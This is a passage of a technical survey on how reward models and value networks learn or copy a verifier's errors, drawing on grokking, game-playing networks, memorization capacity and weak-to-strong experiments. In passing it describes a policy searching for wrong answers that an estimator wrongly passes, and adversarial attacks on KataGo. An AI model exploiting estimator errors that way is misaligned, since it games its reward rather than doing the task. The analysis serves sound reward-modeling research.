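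These networks were trained on correct labels, but Doshi and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic with some of the answers corrupted. In their main example, 35% of the training answers were random. Neurons with periodic weights, similar to the waves that Nanda and colleagues found, computed the true sum, and the remaining neurons stored the corrupted answers. When the researchers removed neurons, starting with the least periodic, the network lost the memorized errors while its accuracy on new sums stayed high.

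Weight decay had the same effect during training. Accuracy on the training answers fell to about 65% because the network gave the true sum for the corrupted examples. When there were many correct examples, the network corrected some errors even without any penalty on the weights. But with too few examples or too many errors, it memorized everything and learned no rule.

There is little reason to expect weight decay to remove a rule-like error in the same way. A network can reuse a few neurons to compute such an error in every case, just as it does for the true rule, so the penalty does not affect those neurons more than the ones that compute the rule. The odd-and-even task of Power and colleagues supports this, since the network kept both operations even though their standard training included weight decay.

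Training time may be a greater obstacle. Nanda and colleagues trained a network for 40,000 passes over the same data, and it generalized after about 10,000. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models for one to four passes. Grokking shows that gradient descent can move from pure memorization to an exact rule, but an estimator trained for an ordinary number of passes may stop long before that.

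### Exact rules in games: Nim

Games provide a verifier that makes no mistakes. The rules determine who has won, and for some games an exact solver can give the true value of any position, so any errors in a value network come from the network itself. Games can still show whether training produces an exact rule, which matters for V whether or not V is correct. But a game network that fails to learn an exception is wrong, while a reward model may be right if the exception it fails to learn was caused by a verifier error.

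The usual training method comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. One network suggests moves and predicts the winner. It plays against itself using a search through possible continuations, and the game results become the training labels for predicting the winner.

Nim is a natural test because the exact rule for who wins depends only on parities. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The rule uses the heap sizes written in binary and counts the 1s in each binary place. The player to move is losing if every count is even and winning otherwise. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps and checked its value network against this rule. They tested all positions for five heaps and 10,000 randomly sampled positions for each of the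 larger games. The last column below follows from the rules of Nim, assuming all positions are equally likely.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Accuracy of the value network | Accuracy of always predicting a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis interpret the decline as a failure to learn parity, and an accuracy of about 50% on seven heaps does show that the network had not learned the rule. But the 90% on five heaps is not evidence that it had learned the rule there, because exactly one position in ten is losing, so a network that always guessed a win would also score 90%. In self-play, the winner and the loser take turns to move, so about half the training labels are losses. That may explain how the networks on the larger boards could do worse than a constant guess.

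The control experiments also had mixed results. With five heaps, a lookup table used in place of the network chose the best move about twice as often as the network did, which suggests that the network was the bottleneck for choosing moves. The table was no better than the network at predicting the winner. In a modified game where each player owned certain heaps and whoever had more counters won, the program learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. Parity therefore seems to be what makes Nim hard, but the evidence is stronger for moves than for values.

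The labels are another possible cause, since they record which player won a game between imperfect players, even if the other should have won. Zhou and Riis cite evidence that even a modest share of wrong labels can make a network do no better than chance at computing the parity of moderately long strings. A deterministic verifier avoids this problem because it always gives the same output the same label.

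Limits on what a network can represent do not explain the failure. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reports a Nim network that scores 100% with directly constructed weights and no lookup table. A similar construction for a reduced version of Connect Four reached 99.28% and needed a list of 751 exceptions.

### Rare positions in Go and chess

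Value networks can also miss a rule that beginners understand if the cases it covers are rare in training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program. The opponent got KataGo to form a large circular group of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

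The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the opponent plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and used the same trick to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

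KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from circular positions. Soon the original opponent lost all 50 games against one of the newer networks, which was set to search only a little. But Wang and colleagues found that, after more training, the opponent won 47% of games against the same network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move. It again won by capturing a circular group.

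Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A KataGo network from May 2024, with more than twice as much of this special practice, still lost 56% of games to a new opponent while searching 65,536 positions per move. They also ran nine alternating rounds of attack and defense. The final defender rarely lost to the opponents it had trained against, but a new opponent trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute beat it in 81% of games at 512 positions per move. Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either.

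People see the different circular groups as minor variations on one idea, but the defended networks seem to have learned only the variations they trained on. If reward models behave similarly, one that has learned a verifier error from a few familiar forms may not reproduce it on an unfamiliar form, even when the same line of the verifier's code causes the error in both. The analogy is loose, because judging a Go group can require looking many moves ahead, while most known verifier errors depend on features visible in the answer.

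Researchers can count every mistake in chess endgames with few pieces, because published tables give the result of perfect play for every such position. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) compared these tables with the moves of Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on AlphaZero's method. The paper counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The networks tested included a weak one from very early in training.

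| Ending | Positions tested | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network | Mistakes, strong network with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and queen against king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 |
| King and pawn against king | 8,596 | 390 | 5 | 0 |
| King and queen against king and rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 |
| King and pawn against king and pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 |

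More training made the network nearly perfect, but its remaining mistakes were unevenly spread. With queen against rook, only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws, and the strong network made mistakes in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the winning positions. Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to the result, and found more mistakes in groups with fewer positions. This pattern fits the view that estimators make errors of their own in rare cases, though the researchers did not count how often each kind of position appeared in training.

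These figures concern chosen moves, and Haque and colleagues left the accuracy of the value predictions to later work. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compares an AlphaZero network's value predictions with the true value of every position in a game small enough to solve completely. The program played optimally, yet its value predictions were often wrong in positions it had rarely or never visited, and it sometimes confidently predicted a loss in a winning position.

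Better labels can remove many of these errors. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) added training labels from exact solvers for Connect Four and for Chomp, a game in which players take bites out of a rectangular grid. The labels showed the best moves, so the comparison with value estimators is indirect. The share of best moves in complete games rose from 78.5% to 84.9% in Connect Four and from 47.4% to 100% on a 10-by-11 Chomp board. From 35 random positions on that Chomp board, however, the program trained with the solver chose a best move in only 29, so the network had not learned the exact rule despite its perfect score in complete games.

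## Whether larger models memorize more of the errors

A network that fails to learn an exact rule can still memorize individual cases if it has enough capacity. But measurements of how much networks can store contradict the idea that small estimators smooth over arbitrary errors because they lack capacity, while large ones memorize them.

### How much a parameter can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding one sequence without having memorized any of it takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorized the sequence gives it a higher probability, so it can be encoded in fewer bits. Random sequences share no patterns, so every bit saved must be information the model has stored about that particular sequence. As the training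 set grew, the total number of bits saved rose and then leveled off, and the researchers took the highest total as the model's capacity.

In models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, memorization capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not use all of the available capacity.

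At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 28,600 bits of arbitrary errors in version C of the running example would fit in about 8,000 parameters. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the most compact code for the errors and a network that already knows which answers are right. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) measured small transformers on random labels, which is closer to an estimator's task, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, an estimator that knew no mathematics, and so had to store all 100,000 verdicts at one bit each, would still need only about 127,000 parameters. A billion-parameter reward model has almost 8,000 times as many.

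Engineers often freeze a pretrained model and train only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* that adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained the whole model. Capacity also depends heavily on where the weights are added. On a model with half a billion parameters, about 400,000 added weights stored 2.27 bits each in the feed-forward layers but only 0.53 in the attention layers. Even in the attention layers, the adapter stored about 215,000 bits, more than seven times what version C needs.

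### Fitting labels that have no pattern

Networks can use their capacity to memorize wrong labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced every label in standard image collections with a random one. Training with unchanged settings still fit the random labels perfectly, and the fitting went quickly once it started. When only some of the labels were random, error on new images rose with the proportion of random labels, toward the 90% expected from guessing among ten classes.

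*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, after this result, good performance on new data can no longer be attributed to networks being too limited to fit noise, because the same network fits random labels perfectly and also does well on new images when the labels are real. The 2016 experiments also found that regularization, meaning weight penalties and other measures against overfitting, was neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

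### What decides whether an estimator memorizes

Networks usually learn regular patterns before they memorize exceptions, as *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found with images. The usual explanation, which the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) repeats, is that examples sharing a pattern change the weights in the same direction, while the changes from arbitrary errors largely cancel out.

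*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) followed this sequence in small transformers that learned four-digit addition from 40,000 sums, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000 the network gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen those sums with correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong first digits, and it eventually reproduced nearly all of them. If training had stopped at step 4,000, a network of the same size would have looked like a smoothing learner.

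Networks do not always learn the rule before they memorize the errors. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, networks learning modular arithmetic fitted the wrong labels slightly sooner than the right ones. The experiments used the whole training set for every update, which can give each wrong label a stronger effect on the update than each right one. The same thing happened with handwritten digits. Grokking is another exception, since networks learn the rule long after they memorize the training data.

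Even when an estimator learns patterns before it memorizes individual examples, stopping training early keeps out only arbitrary errors. A rule-like error is a pattern that many examples share, so the estimator may learn it in the same early phase as the truth.

The number of passes over the data matters because memorizing a label lowers the loss only if the label comes up again. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on two collections of human preferences. They trained each model on 25 different subsets, leaving each pair of responses out of five of them, and compared the model's accuracy on a pair with and without that pair in training. After three passes, the models had memorized most of the pairs. Accuracy on new pairs was highest after one pass, at 65% and 72% for the two collections, and fell to 63% and 69% after three.

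The models used adapters with 22.5 million trainable parameters, which could hold 45 million bits at 2 bits each. The smaller collection has about 58,000 pairs, so its labels contain at most about 58,000 bits. The adapters' capacity was the same after one pass over the data as after three.

Extra passes can do much more damage than that. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when its reward models were trained on the same data a second time. Cohere therefore trained them for one pass on about 4 million lower-quality examples, then on 350,000 better ones. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated passes over the same comparisons made little difference. The three groups used different models and data, so the number of passes alone does not predict the harm.

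Size does affect how quickly a network memorizes. Song and Ye divided the number of bits in a set of random labels by the network's capacity, and called the result the capacity fraction f. Across networks and data sets of different sizes, the number of passes needed to fit the labels was roughly

T = 12.1 × e^(11.1f).

For labels that fill half the network's capacity, the formula gives about 3,100 passes. A network twice as large needs about 190, and one five times as large needs about 37. The formula was fitted to small transformers, and its constants do not carry over to pretrained models, since the reward models of Verhoeven and colleagues memorized most of their data in three passes.

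Song and Ye also trained these networks on modular division, which does have a rule. Many had far more capacity than they needed to store the examples, yet learned the rule without memorizing first. This happened when learning the rule took fewer passes through the data than fitting the same amount of random data. Networks began to memorize first at roughly the size where the two took the same number of passes.

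Regularization also affects memorization, though not decisively. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, networks trained with stronger weight decay had to be larger to fit all the wrong labels. For reward models, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) recommends *label smoothing*, which replaces the targets 1 and 0 with softer ones, such as 0.95 and 0.05. Despite its name, label smoothing does not make an estimator average over a group. If the estimator scores a right answer at 0.95 but the verifier wrongly rejected it, label smoothing reduces the gap between score and target only from 0.95 to 0.90, and the push on the estimator's raw output shrinks by the same amount. The estimator can still memorize the error, but lowering the score below 0.05 does not reduce the loss any further.

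### Storing an error without repeating it

Memorizing errors need not affect a model's outputs on new inputs. Du and colleagues' addition networks did almost perfectly on new sums even after memorizing the wrong answers. Reading predictions from inside the network showed why. At the third of four layers, the predictions gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabeled sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. At the last layer, the memorized digit had replaced the correct one for almost all of these sums.

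The network still added the numbers and then overrode the result in particular cases. For 3536 + 4028, which had the wrong training label 6108, the activation of one neuron that normally responds to sums in that range dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When Du and colleagues restored the neurons' earlier activity, the network lost much of its memory of the wrong answers but still added new numbers correctly.

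*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) gives a general account of this difference. A learner of any size that fits all n training labels stores exactly n × H(Y | X) bits of label noise, where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about a label that remains once the input is known. For version C, this is the same 28,600 bits as before if we treat the unknown list as random.

What differs is how much of the noise reaches new predictions. Nikolaou measures this by imagining that one trains the learner many times on fresh samples and records its prediction for the same new input. The entropy of those predictions is the *expressed information*. It is zero if the prediction never changes, and large if it depends on which wrong labels happened to be in the sample. In one test, five learners fitted 4,096 examples whose labels were wrong 15% of the time:

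| Learner | How it treats a new example | Expressed information (bits) | Error above the minimum (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | Takes the majority label among similar training examples | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | Takes a vote of many decision trees | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | Adds up many trees, each correcting the last | 0.406 | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbor | Copies the label of the closest training example | 0.642 | 12.5 |
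| Single decision tree | Follows one tree grown to full depth | 0.660 | 13.1 |

All five stored the same noise, but their extra error differed by a factor of more than 100. The memorize-and-smooth learner behaves like the exact learner in version C, which reproduces errors only on answers it has seen.

None of the five is a neural network. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) describes overfitting in the deep networks used in practice as *tempered*, meaning that the noise they memorize makes their predictions on new data somewhat worse, however much training data there is. This lies between *benign* overfitting, which does no harm on new data, and *catastrophic* overfitting, which ruins the predictions.

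### Repeating the error rate on new outputs

The clearest evidence that memorized errors can spread to new inputs comes from *Distributional Generalization*. In its main experiment, a network learned to sort small photographs into animals and objects, with 30% of the cats (3% of the training set) mislabeled as objects. After training until it fitted every label, the network classified about 30% of new cats as objects but made few such mistakes with other animals, even though no label had identified any image as a cat.

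A network that had learned the best rule would have labeled every cat an animal, since 70% of them had that label. A related experiment varied the share of one class that carried another class's label. The fitted network repeated these errors at roughly the rate in its training data, whatever that rate was, whereas the best classifier would ignore them until they reached half of the class and then give the whole class the wrong label.

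The paper turns this into a conjecture. Let L(x) be the group to which an example x belongs, y its training label and f(x) the network's verdict. If the same kind of network could learn to recognize the groups from the same number of examples, then on new data

(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y).

Within each group that a learner can recognize, the mix of its verdicts matches the mix of training labels. The researchers proved this for the nearest-neighbor rule and tested it on several kinds of learner. The match did not hold for a simpler network that could not tell cats from dogs, or for a network whose training stopped before it had fitted the labels.

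The labels do not have to be random. AlexNet, an early image classifier, often confuses dog breeds, but it labeled 20.9% of dogs as terriers when 22.4% were. It was wrong about whether an individual dog was a terrier about 9% of the time. Similarly, when a deterministic verifier makes arbitrary errors, an estimator can learn how often they occur but not on which inputs.

Suppose the estimator in version C fits all 100,000 labels and recognizes only two groups, right answers and wrong ones. Under the conjecture, it rejects 5% of new right answers and accepts 5% of new wrong ones. The verifier has the same error rates, but its errors are independent of the estimator's, so the two agree on only 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of new answers, less often than a smoothing learner would agree with the verifier.

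The groups can also be narrower. Suppose a fifth of the answers contain a square root, and the verifier misjudges a quarter of those, in no discernible pattern, but nothing else. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the effect on new answers is more concentrated:

| Recognizable group | Verifier's error rate | Fitted estimator's error rate on new answers | Its agreement with the verifier | Agreement if it smoothed instead |
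|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers ending in a period (version A) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All answers (version C) | 5% | 5% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Answers with a square root | 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 75% |

Outside version A, the estimator makes new errors at the verifier's rate, rather than copying the verifier's errors or averaging them. For a policy, this is worse than averaging, which would give every wrong answer a score of 0.05. The estimator instead gives one wrong answer in twenty a passing score, so a policy that tried fourteen different wrong answers would have about an even chance of finding one that passes, if the errors were independent.

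Training several copies on separate samples and taking a majority vote would remove most of these errors, just as voting over repeated calls would for a verifier with random errors. Nikolaou proves that the variation between copies shrinks exponentially as their number grows, but that mistakes shared by most copies remain. In version A every copy learns the period rule, so a vote changes nothing. Disagreement between copies can therefore reveal arbitrary errors but not rule-like ones.

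The evidence is less clear on how far fitted reward models repeat arbitrary errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for five passes on corrupted preference labels and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better response. Accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 75.7% with half the labels random and 53.2% with all of them random. If half of the random labels were correct by chance, a quarter of all labels were wrong in the half-random case. Reversing a quarter of the clean model's choices would lower its accuracy to about 67%. The observed 75.7% is halfway between 67% and the clean model's 84.3%, which looks like tempered overfitting. But the model also had only half as many reliable labels to learn from, which could explain some of the loss.

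Verhoeven and colleagues found something nearer to the benign case. Their reward models tended to prefer longer responses, and they had to memorize the pairs in which people chose the shorter one. On new pairs the preference for length returned, so the memorized exceptions did not carry over. (These were real human choices, and a preference for a short answer is not necessarily an error.)

Memorization can also damage a model without lowering its accuracy. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that fine-tuned language models kept a stable accuracy on test problems while their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict the test text, rose rapidly. This happened at every model size and amount of data in the study. A similar change could distort an estimator's scores before its yes-or-no verdicts got worse.

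### The peak in test error

The largest networks often don't make the most mistakes on new outputs, even when they memorize the verifier's errors. As a network grows, its error on new data may fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called *double descent*. The peak comes near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the network is just large enough to fit every training label.

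Wrong labels make the peak in test error higher, according to a summary of earlier work in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025). In one experiment in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), test error fell steadily with network width when the labels were clean, but peaked at the threshold when 10% or 20% of them were wrong. Another experiment in that paper showed a peak even without added errors.

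Nikolaou explains the peak with a linear model. At the threshold, the model has just enough freedom to fit every noisy label, so one wrong label can change its predictions everywhere. A larger model can spread the same noise over many directions that barely affect its predictions on new inputs. Beyond the threshold, the model stores a constant amount of noise, but less of it appears in its predictions. A small penalty on the weights removes the peak.

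Based on the storage figures above, the threshold for the running example would be between 8,000 and 127,000 parameters. Gao and colleagues' smallest reward model had 3 million. Few real estimators are likely to be at the peak, though weight decay and short training raise the threshold.

A similar peak can appear during training. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found none in image classifiers when very few labels were wrong. With 2.5% to 5% wrong, the error of wide networks peaked, then fell to its lowest level at the end of training. With 10% wrong, error was lowest before the peak, so stopping early was better. A 5% error rate alone is therefore not a reason to stop early, at least for networks like these.

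Double descent is compatible with the experiment with the cats, because a larger network can do better on new data than one at the threshold and still repeat some of the errors it has memorized. *Distributional Generalization* predicts that classifiers that keep fitting every label will not approach the best possible classifier, even as the network and the data both grow without limit.

### What more parameters change

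Adding parameters mainly makes a model memorize faster. Verhoeven and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model memorized slightly more of its training pairs than their 1-billion-parameter model and did little better on new pairs. If an estimator sees each label only once, even a large increase in size should make little difference to how many arbitrary errors it memorizes.

Rule learning, by contrast, is not limited by storage, since the 320 bits of the period rule would fit in fewer than a hundred parameters. Limited capacity can even favor learning rules. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text began to generalize when the data exceeded the models' capacity, and suggest that a model unable to store examples separately has to use what they have in common. In some of Song and Ye's experiments, the smallest networks that learned modular division had slightly fewer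 parameters than storing the training answers would have required.

Larger networks can nevertheless compute rules that smaller ones cannot, and can learn them from worse data. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, networks were trained on sums, some with wrong labels. Once the networks were large enough to fit every training label, their accuracy on new sums did not fall as they grew further. Some had learned the addition rule even with 80% of their labels wrong, but memorization obscured it in their answers. When the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the networks answered almost every new sum correctly.

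The rule in that experiment was the true one. When a verifier's errors follow a rule, a larger estimator can learn both the truth and that rule more fully, and its capacity does not determine which one it follows when they conflict. In experiments that train strong models on a weaker model's labels, larger students have tended to copy fewer of the weaker model's errors.

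## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

A small trained network can take the place of the verifier. It always gives the same input the same label, and it makes many mistakes. Researchers who have the correct answers can count how many of those mistakes a larger network repeats after training on the labels. The small network's errors fall between rule-like and fully arbitrary. They come from the features it uses, but only its weights describe them exactly. At the storage rate that Morris and colleagues measured, 100 million parameters can hold about 360 million bits, while 50,000 yes-or-no labels carry at most 50,000 bits. The labels therefore can't determine all the small network's errors on new inputs, and a larger network can at best learn their general tendencies.

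### The founding experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large experiment of this kind at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model to represent the people. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the *supervisor*, on correct labels for half the data and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the *student*, on the supervisor's labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its accuracy served as the ceiling. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

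(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

| Task | What the supervisor provided | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary training |
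|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | A probability | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | A move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | The probability that one response is better than another | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

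Larger students recovered a larger share of the gap on the language questions but a smaller share in chess. Reward modeling, the task closest to a value estimator's, had the poorest results. Burns and colleagues leave the reason open, but they found that the student recovered another 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap if they first trained it to predict the text of the conversations, without any preferences. The pretrained student may therefore have struggled partly because it had no ready way to represent what makes a response good.

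### Evidence that students copy errors

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during training. In reward modeling, the fall began well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any label twice, so memorization is an unlikely cause. It seems to have learned patterns in the supervisor's errors that also applied to new examples.

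The agreement between student and supervisor on test questions is further evidence. They can agree on right answers at most as often as the supervisor is right, so if they agree more often than that, they must share some errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student shares at least a third of the supervisor's errors. On all three kinds of task, Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

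Shared errors are not necessarily copied, since a hard question can mislead both models. A later experiment in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) allows a better comparison. It used 15 of the same language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The ceiling model was the same pretrained model as the student, but trained on correct labels. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the students answered 71.9% correctly. Each question had only two possible answers, so the students repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28.1%. Some of these repeated errors may be chance, because two training runs of one model never agree on everything.

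Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right, so this may only mean that larger students know more. The result still counts against the idea that an estimator copies more of its verifier's errors as it grows. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors are hard for pretrained models to fit when there is little fine-tuning data. They expect ordinary training on unlimited data to produce perfect imitation.

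Stronger weight decay, and training only a small set of added weights, brought no significant improvement. This fits the earlier expectation that a penalty on weights does not remove errors that follow a pattern. An added *confidence loss* worked much better on the language questions. It replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture,

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict,

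where α rises to as much as 0.75 during training. If the supervisor's label is 0 and the student's verdict is 1, the target is then 0.75, so the student has little reason to change its mind. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer errors.

With the confidence loss, matching the supervisor's labels no longer minimizes the loss, so training converges on something else. Using the confidence loss also requires some knowledge of the right answers. Burns and colleagues set the student's cut-off so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced data. Engineers training a value estimator would need to know roughly what proportion of the outputs is correct.

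### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error but kept the error rate the same. The simplest of these experiments used a language model's internal features for science questions. The supervisors were linear classifiers restricted to some of the features. The student was a linear classifier that could use all of them, so it could represent any supervisor exactly. It learned from 13,000 yes-or-no labels.

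| Errors in the labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| Those of a supervisor restricted to some features | Hardly more than the supervisor knew, with agreement far above the supervisor's accuracy |
| Random reversals of correct labels | Answers substantially more accurate than the labels |
| Those of a supervisor with 300 features, plus random reversals | Answers about as accurate as that supervisor's were before the reversals |

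The last row most resembles a real answer checker, which makes consistent errors and also has a few mistakes in its answer key. The student averaged out the random errors and learned the ones it could imitate. Each of the first two positions is therefore right about one kind of error, at least for linear classifiers.

Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned whole language models on labels with different patterns of error. They compared a real supervisor's labels with correct labels that they had reversed in one of five ways:

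- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where the ceiling model was least sure
- on the questions where the ceiling model was most confidently right

The share of the gap recovered varied widely between these patterns, even though their error rates were identical. Accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random reversals, but students trained on a real supervisor's errors often improved at first and then began to copy them. Students copied errors much sooner when those errors fell on the longest questions. A verifier program might contain a similar rule, with a threshold on a visible feature such as length, so experiments with a small network as the supervisor probably understate how readily an estimator copies a program's rule-like errors.

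A final experiment made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's label to every question. Students trained in the ordinary way now recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% before. With the confidence loss they recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80%. Only the ease of imitation had changed, as the students and labels were the same. A student that knows the right answer can therefore still copy a wrong label when a simple rule predicts that label. A value estimator would face much the same risk if its input included a log of the verifier's own tests.

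### Why misfit can be a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions a student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to fit the supervisor's labels. Let f be the truth, w the supervisor and s the student, and let d be the average squared difference between two functions. Then

d(s, f) ≤ d(w, f) − d(s, w).

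The last term is the *misfit*. The proof assumes that the student finds the function closest to w within some set, and that this set contains the truth. It also assumes that the set is *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Training only the last linear layer of a network gives a convex set.

The proof is geometric. If the angle at s between the directions to w and f were less than 90 degrees, a small step from s toward f would bring the student closer to w. That step would stay inside the set because the set is convex, which contradicts the assumption that s is the set's closest point to w. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from w to f is at least the sum of the squared distances from w to s and from s to f.

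The running example illustrates the theorem. In version C, the verifier's squared error is 0.05. Suppose the student can only give one score to all right answers and another to all wrong ones. It learns scores of 0.95 and 0.05, which leaves a misfit of 0.0475 and reduces its own squared error to 0.0025. In version A, suppose the student's scores can also depend on the last character of the answer. The student can then match the verifier exactly, so the misfit is zero and there is no gain. The student could represent the correct labels in both versions, but it improves on the verifier only when it cannot represent the verifier's errors.

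In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, which included predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was almost equal to the misfit, as the geometry predicts for linear functions. A linear student can move away from the true function f as well as toward it, so the angle must be exactly 90 degrees if the student's set of functions contains f. The gain was also close to the misfit for three sets of functions that were not convex. The theorem covers squared loss and does not extend to classification.

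Misfit alone does not show that a student has improved. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, giving the student the poorer features, the misfit matched the accuracy the student *lost*.

### When a student corrects wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) covers classification. It treats label errors as deterministic, and uses the term *pseudolabel correction* when a student makes fewer errors than there are in the labels it learned from.

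Their explanation depends on neighboring inputs, such as two paraphrases of the same text. If a wrongly labeled input has many correctly labeled neighbors, and the student tends to give neighbors the same answer, it can't fit the wrong label without making mistakes on the neighbors. The *expansion*, a number c, measures how well connected the correctly and wrongly labeled inputs are. If a sufficiently large group of correctly labeled inputs that the student could get right makes up a share u of all correctly labeled inputs, its neighbors must make up a share greater than cu of the wrongly labeled ones.

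Let α be the error rate of the labels. For a student that always treats neighbors alike and fits the labels well enough, the theorem gives

student's error rate ≤ rate of disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2).

If the student disagrees with the labels at a rate of exactly α, the bound guarantees an improvement only when c is above 2/3.

Lang and colleagues tested this on movie reviews. Their labeling rule called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. They trained a linear classifier on *sentence embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This student could not fit the labels exactly, whereas one that only counted words could have learned the rule exactly and repeated all its errors. Among negative reviews, where c was 0.85, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. Among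 positive reviews, where c was 0.50, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%, so there was no correction. The student figures are the worst of five runs.

In version A of the running example, an answer with a final period and the same answer without one are obvious neighbors. An estimator that ignored the period would correct the verifier's error. But a language model receives the period as part of its input, and its training loss is lower when it treats the two answers differently. Expansion is present, but ordinary training removes the student's tendency to treat neighbors alike.

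### Similarity between student and supervisor

Goel and colleagues looked for a way to predict the gain before training. They measured how often the supervisor and the untrained student agree, corrected for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of them. (The full measure also uses the models' probabilities.)

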